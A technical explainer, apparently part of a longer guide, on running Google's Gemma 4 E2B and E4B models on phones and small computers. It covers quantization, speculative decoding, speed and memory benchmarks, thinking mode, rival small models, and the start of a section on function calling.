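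The simplest method is to round the weights after training, which is a form of post-training quantization. Each weight is rounded to the nearest available value regardless of the others, so the errors can add up. Suppose two weights, 0.14 and 0.34, each multiply an input of 1. Rounding them to one decimal place reduces their total from 0.48 to 0.40. If the second weight were 0.36, it would round to 0.4, and the total would be 0.50, much closer to the original 0.48. Quantization-aware training (QAT) finds adjustments of this kind across billions of weights.

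Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues (2026), in *QUASAR*, give a formula for the damage that rounding does. If w is the list of original weights and r the list of rounded ones, the model's prediction error rises by approximately

increase ≈ ½ (r − w)ᵀ H (r − w)

The matrix H describes how steeply the error rises when each weight, or each pair of weights, changes. Rounding a weight with little influence adds almost no error, and the rounding errors of two weights can cancel each other, as in the example. More careful post-training quantization methods use sample text to estimate which weights matter most and protect those. But these methods start from a finished model, whose weights never adapted to the coarser values.

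During QAT, the training software keeps a full-precision copy of every weight. At each step, it runs the model with rounded weights and measures the prediction error. Normally it would then calculate how a tiny change in each weight affects the error. But a tiny change to a weight of 0.34 has no effect, because the weight still rounds to 0.3. QAT therefore calculates the correction for the rounded weight and applies it to the full-precision copy. After many small corrections, the copy may pass 0.35, and the rounded value becomes 0.4.

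These corrections are slightly off because they are right for a weight of 0.3, not 0.34. Counathe and colleagues attribute some of QAT's remaining quality loss to this mismatch. Their method reduces the mismatch by choosing a better scale for each group at every training step.

### Q4_0 and the mobile format

The QAT models that Lacombe and Sanseviero announced in June 2026 come in two formats. Q4_0 suits laptops and desktop computers, where llama.cpp and related programs can run it. The mobile format exists only for E2B and E4B. Google's documentation lists these memory requirements, compared with 11.4 GB and 17.9 GB at 16 bits:

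| | Q4_0 | Mobile | Mobile, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2.9 GB | 1.1 GB | 0.84 GB |
| E4B | 4.5 GB | 2.5 GB | 2.2 GB |

According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, the mobile format mixes 2-bit and 4-bit weights and uses one scale for each channel (a row of a weight matrix). It also converts activations, the model's intermediate results, to 8-bit numbers. The phone can then multiply small whole numbers, which takes less energy than multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers. Google sets the activation scales in advance, so the phone doesn't have to calculate them for each input.

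Google compressed some parts of E2B more than others. leok7v's *Model Card for gemma-4-E2B-it (QAT, GGUF)* lists the precision of each part in a repackaged copy of the mobile version. The feed-forward networks in the last 20 layers, the final multiplication over the vocabulary and the audio encoder have 2-bit weights. Attention, the feed-forward networks in the first 15 layers and the per-layer embedding (PLE) tables have 4-bit weights, and the image encoder has 8-bit weights. The last 20 layers are also the ones that reuse keys and values from earlier layers.

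E4B keeps more of its precision than E2B does. *Gemma 4 QAT*, a guide by Unsloth, which makes tools for open models, lists only two blocks of 2-bit weights in the mobile E4B, both embeddings. On average, E2B's effective parameters take a little under 3 bits each and E4B's take about 4. E4B has twice as many effective parameters as E2B, but they take up nearly three times as much memory.

### Why E2B is still a 2.58 GB download

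Google's memory figures for E2B, 2.9 GB for Q4_0 and 1.1 GB for the mobile version, don't cover the same parts of the model. The Q4_0 figure includes all 5.1 billion parameters at 4 bits each, plus 20% for overhead. The mobile figure must leave out the PLE tables, because with them E2B's 4.6 billion text parameters would take 1.15 GB even at 2 bits each. Without the tables, the Q4_0 calculation would give about 1.5 GB, so most of the drop comes from leaving the tables in flash storage, not from using fewer bits.

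Google's LiteRT-LM file for E2B is 2.58 GB, according to the model card on Hugging Face. The main text weights take up 0.79 GB, and the embedding tables, which the download has to include, take up 1.12 GB. The remaining 0.67 GB includes the image and audio encoders, which the software loads only when an app needs them.

*gemma 4 E4B it litert lm*, a copy of the model card for E4B, lists a file size of 3.65 GB, including 2.24 GB of main weights and 0.67 GB of embedding tables. E4B's PLE tables contain a fifth more numbers than E2B's but take up much less space, because Google stores them at about 2 bits per number instead of 4.

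A later file list on Hugging Face includes E2B builds of 2.95 to 3.29 GB for particular Intel, Qualcomm and Google chips, and one of about 2 GB for web browsers. For llama.cpp, Unsloth lists a plain Q4_0 conversion of E2B at 3.35 GB and its own version, which stores the embeddings in fewer bits, at 2.62 GB.

### How much quality is lost

Google's documentation says that QAT models perform "nearly identically" to the originals, but the technical report gives no benchmark scores for them. Counathe and colleagues tested several Q4_0 versions of E4B on ten benchmarks of reasoning, coding and long inputs. One benchmark, LongProc, tests whether a model can follow a procedure through a long output.

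| E4B version | Average of all ten | LongProc | Average of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 38.1 | 56.7 | 36.1 |
| Plain rounding after training | 30.6 | 39.0 | 29.7 |
| Rounding guided by sample text | 35.2 | 46.2 | 34.0 |
| Google's QAT model | 35.6 | 57.8 | 33.2 |

E4B lost 7.5 points with plain rounding and 2.5 with quantization-aware training (QAT). Rounding guided by sample text did nearly as well as QAT without retraining. QAT's small lead comes entirely from LongProc, and guided rounding is slightly ahead on the other nine tests. A developer who has fine-tuned E4B and can't repeat Google's QAT can still get most of the benefit from guided rounding.

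The remaining loss is in hard reasoning and some long-input tests. On HMMT 2026, a mathematics competition, the original scored 32.8, Google's QAT model 29.0 and the plainly rounded model 18.8. The QAT model's largest drop, from 15.4 to 9.4, was on MRCR conversations of at least 64,000 tokens, where it had to tell similar replies apart. It lost only 0.4 points on the easier RULER tasks. Counathe and colleagues note that rounding errors can build up over long contexts, which may have contributed to the losses on both kinds of test.

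The paper's training method tied with Google's in Q4_0, at 35.6. In a similar 4-bit format for server software, the paper's model scored 35.8 and Google's scored 34.0. The paper's training took five hours, so the official 4-bit models could probably still be improved with a short training run.

A QAT model can also lose quality in conversion. When Unsloth converted Google's QAT weights to Q4_0 with llama.cpp's standard method, the most likely next token stayed the same 89.3% of the time for E2B and 90.9% for E4B. Training had moved the weights to values that fit one set of scales, but llama.cpp calculated its own scales and rounded the weights again. If the scale in the earlier example changed from 0.1 to 0.0875, a weight of 0.30 would become 0.26.

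Unsloth's own converter preserves the original values almost exactly and raises the agreement to more than 98% for both models. Unsloth has an interest in promoting its files, and lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy, since a different next token may be just as good. But its files are also smaller than the plain conversions, so there is little reason to prefer the plain ones.

None of these benchmark tests covers the mobile version of E2B, which has many 2-bit weights. According to the leok7v model card, the 2-bit layers keep their quality because of QAT, but the card gives no scores. Results for another small model suggest that scores can fall sharply at 2 bits. Counathe and colleagues applied standard QAT to Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which averaged 68.4 at 16 bits, 65.2 at 4 bits and 20.5 at 2 bits. E2B should lose much less, because attention and the early layers keep 4 bits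 and Google may have trained it for much longer. Even so, Google's published scores may not apply to the mobile file, so developers should test it on their app's own task.

Compressing the weights to 8 bits seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. *Gemma-4-E2B-it*, the page for a version of E2B with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, reports no statistically detectable difference from the original on 400 MMLU questions. A test of that size could miss a loss of a few points.

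### A small model that guesses ahead

Compression reduces the data that E2B reads in each pass through its layers. Speculative decoding uses a drafter to produce more tokens per pass. The technical report credits this method to Leviathan and colleagues (2023).

*A Visual Guide to Gemma 4* explains speculative decoding with the proverb "Actions speak louder than words". After "Actions speak", the drafter might propose "louder", "than", "words" and a full stop as the next four tokens. E2B then processes all four in a single pass, as it would a short prompt, and makes its own prediction at each position. If its predictions match, it keeps all four and adds a fifth token from the same pass. If the drafter had proposed "louder than pens", E2B would keep "louder than", replace "pens" with its own prediction and discard anything after it. Each pass therefore produces at least one token.

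When the software draws tokens at random instead of taking the most likely one, it accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the probability the main model gives that token and q is the probability the drafter gave it. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the drafter gave less probability than the main model did. Every possible answer is then exactly as likely as it would be without a drafter.

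E2B's drafter has 76 million parameters and E4B's has 77 million. Each has four layers, three local and one global, with a width of 256. To draft its first token, E2B's drafter takes the output of the main model's last layer, a vector of 1,536 numbers. It joins this to the newest token's embedding, which is the same length, and compresses the result to 256 numbers. This lets the drafter reuse work that E2B has already done. For later tokens it has to use its own output in place of the main model's, so those guesses are based on weaker information.

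The drafter also reads the main model's KV cache instead of building its own, so it needs no prefill. Its local layers use the last local keys and values that E2B stored, and its global layer uses the last global ones.

Choosing a token would normally take more computation than any other step in such a small model. Scoring all 262,144 tokens with 256 numbers each takes 67 million multiplications, and a table of that size would account for most of the drafter's parameters. Google therefore grouped similar tokens into clusters. The drafter scores the clusters first, then only the tokens in the highest-scoring clusters. This reduces the width of the final multiplication from about 262,000 to 4,096, and the technical report says that the main model accepts a similar share of the drafts.

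### When drafting saves time

Suppose the main model accepts each drafted token with probability a, and the drafter proposes k tokens. The pass always produces one token. It produces a second if the first draft is right, which has probability a, a third if the first two are right, which has probability a², and so on. The expected number of tokens per pass is therefore

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

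With a = 0.7 and k = 4, this comes to 2.8. Drafting eight tokens instead of four would raise it only to 3.2, because the later tokens are rarely accepted. Raising the acceptance rate to 0.9 while still drafting four tokens helps more, giving 4.1.

The actual speedup is smaller, because drafting takes time and checking several tokens takes longer than processing one. Google reports that the drafter speeds up decoding by up to 2.2 times on phone GPUs and up to 1.5 times on phone CPUs. CPUs gain less because they have less arithmetic capacity to spare. Google's speeds for E2B on a Galaxy S26 Ultra suggest that checking four extra tokens lengthens a pass by roughly 5% on the GPU and a third on the CPU, if a short batch runs as efficiently as a long prompt.

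On a CPU, a drafter with a low acceptance rate can slow generation down. At an acceptance rate of 0.3, a pass produces only 1.4 tokens on average, and drafting and checking could take as much time as the extra tokens save. Google recommends the drafter for every task on GPUs and for E4B on CPUs. For E2B on CPUs, Google recommends it for rewriting, summarizing and coding but warns that free-form prompts may run slightly slower. A rewritten text repeats much of its source, which makes the next words easier to predict. E4B benefits more reliably because each of its passes takes longer, while its drafter is almost the same size as E2B's.

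In *Gemma 4 E2B + LiteRT-LM 0.10.x on Mali GPU*, a developer tested whether the drafter was causing errors in function calls on a Pixel 10a by running the same 357 test cases with Google's current model file and with the one from before the drafter was added. The comparison ruled out the drafter as the main cause.

### Google's speed and memory tests

Google measured both models in LiteRT-LM with a 1,024-token prompt and a 256-token answer. Speeds are in tokens per second, and memory figures are peak usage.

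| Device and processor | E2B prefill | E2B decode | E2B memory | E4B prefill | E4B decode | E4B memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy S26 Ultra, CPU | 557 | 47 | 1.7 GB | 195 | 18 | 3.3 GB |
| Galaxy S26 Ultra, GPU | 3,808 | 52 | 0.7 GB | 1,293 | 22 | 0.7 GB |
| iPhone 17 Pro, CPU | 532 | 25 | 0.6 GB | 159 | 10 | 1.0 GB |
| iPhone 17 Pro, GPU | 2,878 | 56 | 1.5 GB | 1,189 | 25 | 3.4 GB |
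| MacBook Pro M4 Max, CPU | 901 | 42 | 0.7 GB | 277 | 27 | 0.9 GB |
| MacBook Pro M4 Max, GPU | 7,835 | 160 | 1.6 GB | 2,560 | 101 | 3.2 GB |
| Windows laptop (Intel Lunar Lake), CPU | 435 | 30 | 3.5 GB | 173 | 17 | 9.4 GB |
| Windows laptop (Intel Lunar Lake), GPU | 3,751 | 48 | 3.5 GB | 1,202 | 25 | 7.1 GB |
| Raspberry Pi 5, CPU | 133 | 8 | 1.5 GB | 51 | 3 | 3.1 GB |

The tests measured performance under favorable conditions, with a context length of only 2,048 tokens and caches already set up. The reported wait for the first word excludes the time to load the model, and Google doesn't say whether the drafter was on.

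On the S26 Ultra's GPU, E2B starts to answer after 0.3 seconds and takes about 5 seconds to write 256 tokens. On the CPU, it starts after 1.8 seconds and takes about 5.5 seconds to write them. The GPU makes prefill nearly seven times as fast but decode only about 10% faster.

Prefill is limited mainly by arithmetic, which the GPU does much faster than the CPU, while decode is limited by the speed of the RAM that both processors share. At these speeds, the GPU performs about 14 trillion operations a second during prefill but only about 0.24 trillion during decode. The GPU speeds up decode more on the iPhone (2.3 times) and the MacBook (3.8 times). Google's CPU tests used four threads, which may have been too few to use all of those devices' memory bandwidth.

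E4B's speed also depends on how many bytes it reads. Its main weights take up 2.8 times as much memory as E2B's, and it generates text 2.4 times more slowly on the S26 Ultra's GPU.

The memory figures aren't comparable between devices, because Google had to measure them differently on each operating system. The figure for E2B on the S26 Ultra's GPU is less than 0.7 GB, although the model's main weights alone take 0.79 GB. Google lists this figure as CPU memory, so it probably omits weights that the GPU holds. The iPhone's CPU figure is also too low to include all the weights, perhaps because iOS doesn't count file data that it can read again from flash. The S26 Ultra's CPU figures and the iPhone's GPU figures look more complete, and they suggest that an app needs about 1.5 to 1.7 GB for E2B and 3.3 to 3.4 GB for E4B.

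On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer that costs far less than these phones, E2B takes 7.8 seconds to start and then more than half a minute to write the answer. E4B takes 20.5 seconds to start and then nearly a minute and a half to write it. Those speeds suit background jobs better than conversation. E2B is faster on boards with an accelerator, writing 24 tokens a second on the GPU of NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano and 32 on the NPU of a Qualcomm Dragonwing board. In the Chrome browser on the MacBook, it writes 74 tokens a second, less than half its speed in a native program.

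### Independent speed tests

Beebom's *I Tested On-Device AI on Android and iPhone* largely confirms Google's figures for the fastest phones. The technology site ran E2B three times on each chip in Google's AI Edge Gallery app, which uses LiteRT-LM, with a 256-token prompt and a 256-token answer.

| Chip and processor | Seconds to first word | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Apple A19 Pro, GPU | 0.10 | 51.3 |
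| Apple A19 Pro, CPU | 0.38 | 37.0 |
| Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, GPU | 0.13 | 48.6 |
| Dimensity 9500, GPU | 0.29 | 16.5 |

On the A19 Pro and Snapdragon chips, which are in Google's two test phones, GPU speeds are within 10% of Google's figures. E2B generated text only a third as fast on the Dimensity 9500, another flagship chip, so an app developer can't assume that every flagship phone will match the two in Google's table.

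Android Authority's *I tested Google's upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026) measured the speed of preview versions on a Pixel 10 Pro XL in April. Nano 4 Fast, which is based on E2B and ran on the phone's AI accelerator, averaged 19 tokens a second. Nano 4 Full, based on E4B, averaged 5.3 and sometimes fell to 2. The older Nano 3 averaged 9.6. The reviewer estimated token counts from the number of characters and divided by the total waiting time, which includes prefill, so these figures understate decode speed.

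Nano 4 Fast was about twice as fast as Nano 3, while Google had claimed up to four times. It often wrote 50% more text for the same request, and sometimes twice as much, so it frequently took about as long as Nano 3 to finish an answer.

### Energy, heat and crashes

According to Android Authority, Google's claim of up to 60% less battery use compares Nano 4 Fast on the phone's AI accelerator with earlier versions. It doesn't show that an accelerator uses less energy than a CPU or GPU running the same model. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026) compared them on several other models and found that NPUs can use roughly two to four times as much energy during decode. NPUs are designed for dense arithmetic, and decode involves little of it.

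Speed also depends on the software. On a OnePlus 15, the same study ran Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model somewhat smaller than E2B, on the NPU with three programs. Prefill ran at 1,464 tokens a second with the fastest program, 701 with the second and 115 with llama.cpp. The differences between programs were much smaller on the CPU and GPU. A poor result on an NPU may therefore be due more to the program than to the chip.

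All of these energy tests were short, and the researchers kept the phones cool enough to avoid throttling. In ordinary use, the usual power settings can drive the processor and memory to their top speeds during a long answer (*EnerInfer*, 2026), and the phone warms up. *HybridInfer* (2026) measured Llama 3.2 3B on a recent Qualcomm phone GPU at 14 to 24 tokens a second while the phone was cool and 4 to 13 under sustained load. If E2B slowed down by the same proportion on the S26 Ultra, it would write 15 to 28 tokens a second instead of 52. That is still faster than most people read, but E4B would drop to between 6 and 12.

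In the same study, the app crashed or was shut down after about 4 to 12 requests in a row. The crash logs pointed to MLC-LLM, the software that ran the model, and to the GPU driver. Heat made the problem worse but wasn't its only cause, since the same failures occurred when the phone was cool. LiteRT-LM, a different program, may be more stable, but Google's tests of a single prompt and answer can't show how it behaves over a long session.

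## Thinking mode and how well the models reason

E2B does the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question. Each token passes through 35 layers before the model picks the next one. That is enough to recall a capital city, but a problem with many dependent steps can need more computation than 35 layers can do. Writing the steps down gets around this limit because each token the model writes gives it another pass through the layers, and attention lets it use the intermediate results already in the text.

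In thinking mode, the model first writes a reasoning trace, in which it can try an approach, check the result and start again, and then writes its answer. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, Google added the mode during instruction tuning, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

### How an app turns thinking on

Thinking is controlled by a control token, a vocabulary entry reserved for formatting, like the one that opens a user's turn. A developer turns thinking on by putting the token at the start of the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's first message, and turns it off by removing the token. Few developers have to write the token by hand. In the Transformers library, they set an option called "enable_thinking", and the library adds it. SGLang, a program for serving models to many users, leaves thinking off unless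 a request asks for it.

The trace begins with a channel marker and the word "thought" and ends with a closing marker. Everything after it is the answer, so an app can hide the trace from the user.

With thinking off, the larger Gemma 4 models still write the opening and closing thinking markers, with nothing between them. E2B and E4B omit the markers and start directly with the answer, according to Google DeepMind. If a developer moves an app from the 12B model to E2B, code that waits for a closing marker would never find one.

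An app normally resends the earlier conversation with each new message. Google DeepMind tells developers to include the model's past answers but not its past traces. It doesn't explain why, but one obvious reason is to save space. At 2,000 tokens each, 16 traces would fill the 32,000 tokens that LiteRT-LM allows. Old traces can also contain abandoned ideas and wrong intermediate results, which the model might pick up in a later turn.

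Dropping a trace requires a little extra computation. The model calculated the cached keys and values for its answer while the trace was still in the context, so they no longer match the context once the trace is gone. The software has to run the answer through prefill again, which takes about a twentieth of a second for 200 tokens on a fast phone GPU.

Function calls are the exception, and Google DeepMind tells developers to preserve the trace in turns that include them. If a user asks for a train ticket to Rome, the model may write a trace, request a search and receive the timetable before it answers. The trace may contain its plan for the remaining steps, which the model would otherwise have to work out again.

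### Test results with thinking on

Google ran the tests below with thinking on for E2B and E4B. Gemma 3 27B has no thinking mode.

| Test | Content | E2B | E4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | Academic and professional subjects, up to ten answer options | 60.0 | 69.4 | 67.6 |
| MMMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions in many languages | 67.4 | 76.6 | 70.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, four options | 43.4 | 58.6 | 42.4 |
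| AIME 2026 | Problems from a US school mathematics competition | 37.5 | 42.5 | 20.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming-contest problems | 44.0 | 52.0 | 29.1 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests, scored as a chess-style rating | 633 | 940 | 110 |
| SciCode | Programming tasks from scientific research | 21.0 | 24.0 | 21.0 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | Difficult puzzles that test many kinds of reasoning | 21.9 | 33.1 | 19.3 |
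| IFBench | Unfamiliar instructions about the form of an answer | 38.0 | 44.0 | 32.0 |
| IFEval | More common instructions about form, such as length limits | 94.6 | 96.7 | 90.4 |

E4B's lead over E2B varies considerably by benchmark. It is 5 points on AIME, or one and a half problems out of 30, and 15 points on GPQA Diamond. Knowledge may partly explain the larger gap on GPQA Diamond, since graduate science questions require it as well as reasoning, and E4B has twice as many effective parameters to store it in. It can't be the whole explanation, because E4B also leads by 11 points on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which depends less on facts.

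Both models follow almost all of the instructions in IFEval but fewer than half of those in IFBench. They probably learned to follow common kinds of instructions in training, but not instructions in general. A score of 95 on IFEval is therefore little guarantee that a model will produce an unusual output format, and developers who need one would benefit from testing it.

On easier maths problems, the models do much better, and size matters less. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026) tested seven models with short limits on output. With worked examples in the prompt, E2B solved 71% of the GSM8K problems and E4B solved 75%. On the three easiest of the five levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, both solved 69%. E4B's lead was much larger outside maths. It scored 89% to E2B's 73% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions,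 and 71% to 52% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

In this study, the much larger 26B model had a best weighted average of 77.6%, against 75.8% for E4B, and the difference was not statistically significant. But on AIME, a maths competition, the 26B model scores 88.3, more than twice as high as E4B. Someone preparing for a maths competition would therefore notice the difference between the models far more than someone who mostly needs help with everyday arithmetic.

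### Thinking on and off in the same model

Google's tables don't show how much of each score comes from thinking. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many models, tested the models with thinking on and off in spring 2026. Design for Online's *Gemma 4 E2B (Reasoning)* (2026) and *Gemma 4 E2B (Non-reasoning)* (2026) reproduce its results for E2B. The results for E4B come from Design for Online's *Gemma 4 E4B (Reasoning)* (2026) and LLMBase's *Model Comparison*.

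| Test | E2B, off | E2B, on | E4B, off | E4B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (average of several tests) | 12.1 | 15.2 | 14.8 | 18.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 40.5 | 43.3 | 54.9 | 57.6 |
| IFBench | 33.6 | 38.0 | 40.5 | 44.2 |
| Reasoning over long documents | 15.0 | 15.0 | 18.0 | 30.7 |
| SciCode | 20.4 | 20.9 | 3.9 | 24.4 |

Thinking mode raised both models' GPQA scores by less than 3 points, which is five or six of the test's 198 questions. It added about 4 points on IFBench. It helped E4B a lot on long documents but didn't help E2B, perhaps because E2B often fails to find the relevant passages.

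E4B's 3.9 on SciCode with thinking off looks like a fault in the test run. It is far below E2B's 20.4 and even below the 8.1 that LLMBase lists for the older Gemma 3n E4B. A model that writes good code could score this low if it put the code in the wrong format. The low score also lowers E4B's index with thinking off, so the 4-point gain on the index probably overstates the benefit of thinking mode.

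The gains may be small partly because the models write out their working anyway. Android Authority asked the preview versions of Gemini Nano 4, which did not yet have a thinking mode, to solve 3x + 27 = 48 without writing any steps. The version based on E2B wrote three lines of algebra and got the right answer, 7. The older Nano 3 wrote no steps and answered 8. Manik and Wang's results fit this explanation, since asking E4B to reason step by step left its GSM8K score unchanged at 79.0%.

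Thinking also helps little with problems caused by how the model represents text. Both Nano 4 previews counted two r's in "strawberry". A model receives tokens, not letters, so it has to rely on what it learned in training about how each token is spelled. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested larger models on tasks of this kind. Thinking made no difference to Gemma 4 31B, and it lowered the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B from 90% to 82% when the prompt included one worked example.

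*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) tested how well models could predict individual people's answers to a survey. Turning on thinking changed a Gemma 4 model's accuracy by no more than two percentage points and made it take five times as long. With thinking on, the predictions matched differences between people slightly better.

Thinking mode should help most with long calculations. In maths and programming, a single mistake spoils the result, so the model has more to gain from checking its work. However, there appear to be no published AIME (maths) or LiveCodeBench (programming) scores for E2B or E4B with thinking off, so the gains on GPQA shouldn't be taken as typical of either field.

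Much of the improvement since Gemma 3n appears even with thinking mode off. Gemma 3n E4B scored 29.6 on GPQA Diamond, while Gemma 4 E4B scores 54.9 with thinking off. The E2B score rose from 22.9, according to LLMBase, to 40.5 with thinking off. Guessing would score about 25, so the older E2B did no better than chance. On the Intelligence Index, each model achieves about two thirds of its gain over its predecessor with thinking off.

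### The comparison with Gemma 3 27B

The technical report's claim that E2B roughly matches Gemma 3 27B with a tenth of the parameters holds only if you count effective parameters. The claim also appears to compare Gemma 4 scores with thinking on to Gemma 3 scores with it off. Google DeepMind's model card marks Gemma 3 27B as "no think", and Google's product page labels only the Gemma 4 results as thinking. The technical report is less clear, because the caption of its main table says all models use thinking mode unless otherwise stated and makes no exception for Gemma 3.

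Artificial Analysis's scores with thinking off allow a fairer comparison with Gemma 3 27B. E2B scores 40.5 on GPQA Diamond, compared with the 42.4 Google reports for Gemma 3 27B. It is slightly ahead on IFBench, 33.6 to 32.0, and slightly behind on SciCode, 20.4 to 21.0. These figures come from two testers, but their scores for E2B with thinking on differ by no more than 0.1 points on any of the three tests. On the April version of the Intelligence Index, E2B scored 12.1 without thinking and Gemma 3 27B scored 10.

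So the claim holds on these tests, even without a reasoning trace. It fails for broad knowledge, where E2B trails the older model by almost 8 points on MMLU Pro and by 3 on MMMLU, even though only E2B had thinking on. It also fails for some long inputs, since E2B is far behind on GraphWalks.

E2B leads the old model by 17 points on AIME and 15 on LiveCodeBench, but thinking probably contributes a good deal to both scores. The leads may be smaller in an app that keeps thinking off to save time. E4B is a safer replacement because it scores higher than the old model on every test in Google's table.

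E2B and E4B scored better than the larger 31B model on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions by Artificial Analysis. The test adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones, and doesn't penalize a model for declining to answer. In the company's April review of Google's models, E2B scored −24, E4B −20 and the 31B model −45. All three scores are negative, which means the models gave more wrong answers than right ones. E2B almost certainly knows fewer facts than the 31B model, so it must have declined to answer far more often, which is useful in a phone assistant with no internet connection.

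### Waiting for the trace

E2B generates 52 tokens a second on the Galaxy S26 Ultra's GPU, so a 2,000-token reasoning trace takes about 38 seconds. On a Raspberry Pi 5, it generates 8 tokens a second, and the same trace takes more than four minutes. The user sees none of the answer until the trace is finished.

| Model and device | Tokens per second | 200-token answer | 2,000-token trace |
|---|---|---|---|
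| E2B, Galaxy S26 Ultra | 52 | 4 seconds | 38 seconds |
| E4B, Galaxy S26 Ultra | 22 | 9 seconds | 91 seconds |
| E2B, Raspberry Pi 5 | 8 | 25 seconds | 4 minutes |
| E4B, Raspberry Pi 5 | 3 | 67 seconds | 11 minutes |

These times assume the device stays cool. If heat slowed E2B on the phone to 15–28 tokens a second, the trace would take from one minute to a little over two minutes.

The figure of 2,000 tokens is realistic for hard tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 E4B*, the model wrote 17.5 million tokens in the company's current set of tests. That set has about 6,250 task attempts, counting repeats, so the model averaged roughly 2,800 tokens per attempt, including the answer. The number varies widely, since some attempts are single questions and others are long series of actions.

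This is brief for a reasoning model. The median for open-weight models in E4B's size class was 85.7 million tokens, or about 13,700 per attempt. At E4B's speed on the S26 Ultra, an attempt of that length would take over ten minutes instead of two. On a phone, a model that reasons briefly can be more useful than a slightly more accurate one that reasons at length.

Setting a low output limit to save time is risky, because the model may run out of tokens before it answers. Manik and Wang allowed 512 tokens for each GSM8K problem. Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model that always writes a reasoning trace, gave no usable final answer to at least 95% of the problems, so it scored close to zero on problems it may well have been able to solve.

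For questions that depend on knowledge, switching from E2B to E4B is often a better use of time than turning on thinking. E4B with thinking off scores 54.9 on GPQA Diamond, compared with 43.3 for E2B with thinking on, and it also leads on IFBench, 40.5 to 38.0. On the S26 Ultra, E4B could write a 600-token answer, including some reasoning steps, in 27 seconds, while E2B would need 42 seconds for a 2,000-token thinking trace and a 200-token answer. However, an app needs about twice as much RAM for E4B.

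An app can also turn thinking on or off for each request. Summaries, rewriting and simple replies rarely need a reasoning trace, while a budget calculation or a scheduling problem may justify a wait of half a minute. A token at the start of the system prompt controls thinking, so the app can switch modes without loading a second model. However, it has to process the prompt again after each switch, because changing the first token invalidates everything after it in the cache.

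### Small rivals in late 2026

In April, Artificial Analysis gave E2B 15 and E4B 19 on its Intelligence Index. On a later version of the index, E4B scored 9, according to the company's *Claude Sonnet 5 vs. Gemma 4 E4B*, and E2B scored an estimated 8. By late November, E4B's score was 5 on a still newer version, and the company listed no current score for E2B.

The models had not changed, but Artificial Analysis had replaced its tests with harder ones and, from June, given more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps (Artificial Analysis, 2026). These tasks make up 60% of the score in the current version (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). Some of them are work few people would ask a phone to do, such as office projects with thousands of source files, on which the model may take up to 500 turns.

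E4B scores half the median for its class, which is 10. However, the company sorts models by total parameters, so E4B, with 8 billion, is in a class with models of up to 40 billion, many of them too large to fit on a phone.

A second measure, the Progress Index, estimates general ability from all the company's tests. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* ranks the models nearest to E2B and E4B in effective size. The two larger models in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*.

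| Model | Developer | Parameters | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon 7B | Institute of Foundation Models | 7 billion | 263 |
| Gemma 4 31B, thinking on | Google | 30.7 billion | 254 |
| K2 Horizon 3.7B | Institute of Foundation Models | 3.7 billion | 242 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | OpenBMB | 2.6 billion | 221 |
| LFM3-1.7B | Liquid AI | 1.7 billion | 216 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | IBM | 3 billion | 191 |
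| Qwen3.5 2B, thinking on | Alibaba | 2.3 billion | 177 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | NVIDIA | 4 billion | 176 |

K2 Horizon 3.7B and E4B can be compared indirectly through Gemma 4 31B. K2 Horizon 3.7B scored 12 points below the 31B model, with about an eighth of the parameters. On the April index, E4B scored less than half as much as the 31B model, 19 to 39. K2 Horizon 3.7B is therefore very probably stronger than E4B on text. It is harder to infer whether E2B still beats models such as LFM3-1.7B or Qwen3.5 2B, because the two indexes use different scales.

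K2 Horizon 3.7B would also be no harder to run. At 4 bits per weight, its parameters take about 1.9 GB, compared with 2.24 GB for E4B's main weights. LFM3-1.7B would take about 0.85 GB, close to E2B's 0.79 GB, and would be a much smaller download than E2B because it has no per-layer embedding tables.

Older rivals mostly did worse than E4B in Manik and Wang's tests. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B beat it on GSM8K, 82% to 75%, but trailed it on MATH, 64% to 69%, and by a wide margin on ARC-Challenge. Microsoft's Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, with 3.8 billion parameters, had a weighted average of only 30%. The Phi models sometimes failed because their output had no final answer, so their low averages are a poor measure of reasoning ability.

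*Synthetic Personalities* also included Ministral 3, a small open model from the French company Mistral. Thinking slowed it by a factor of three, compared with five for Gemma 4, and raised its accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. The rankings cover only models with downloadable weights, so they leave out Apple's built-in phone model.

The Intelligence Index consists mainly of English text, and Artificial Analysis tests speech and other languages separately. A developer who wants a text-only assistant now has good reason to try K2 Horizon or LFM3 before E4B or E2B. The text scores are less decisive for an app that also has to understand recordings, because a text-only rival needs a separate speech recognition model, which takes up additional memory.

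## Function calling and agents on the device

A language model only produces text, so it can't look up a train, read the battery level or switch on a lamp by itself. Function calling connects its text to actions like these. The developer describes a function to the model, the model writes a structured request to use it, and the app carries out the request as ordinary code. Google warns developers that a Gemma model can't execute anything on its own, so the app controls whether a request runs.

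An agent makes a series of function calls toward a goal, with the model using each result to pick the next call until it treats the task as finished. Turning on the flashlight takes one call, but finding a train that fits the user's calendar, buying the ticket and emailing the receipt takes an agent, because each step depends on the results of earlier ones.

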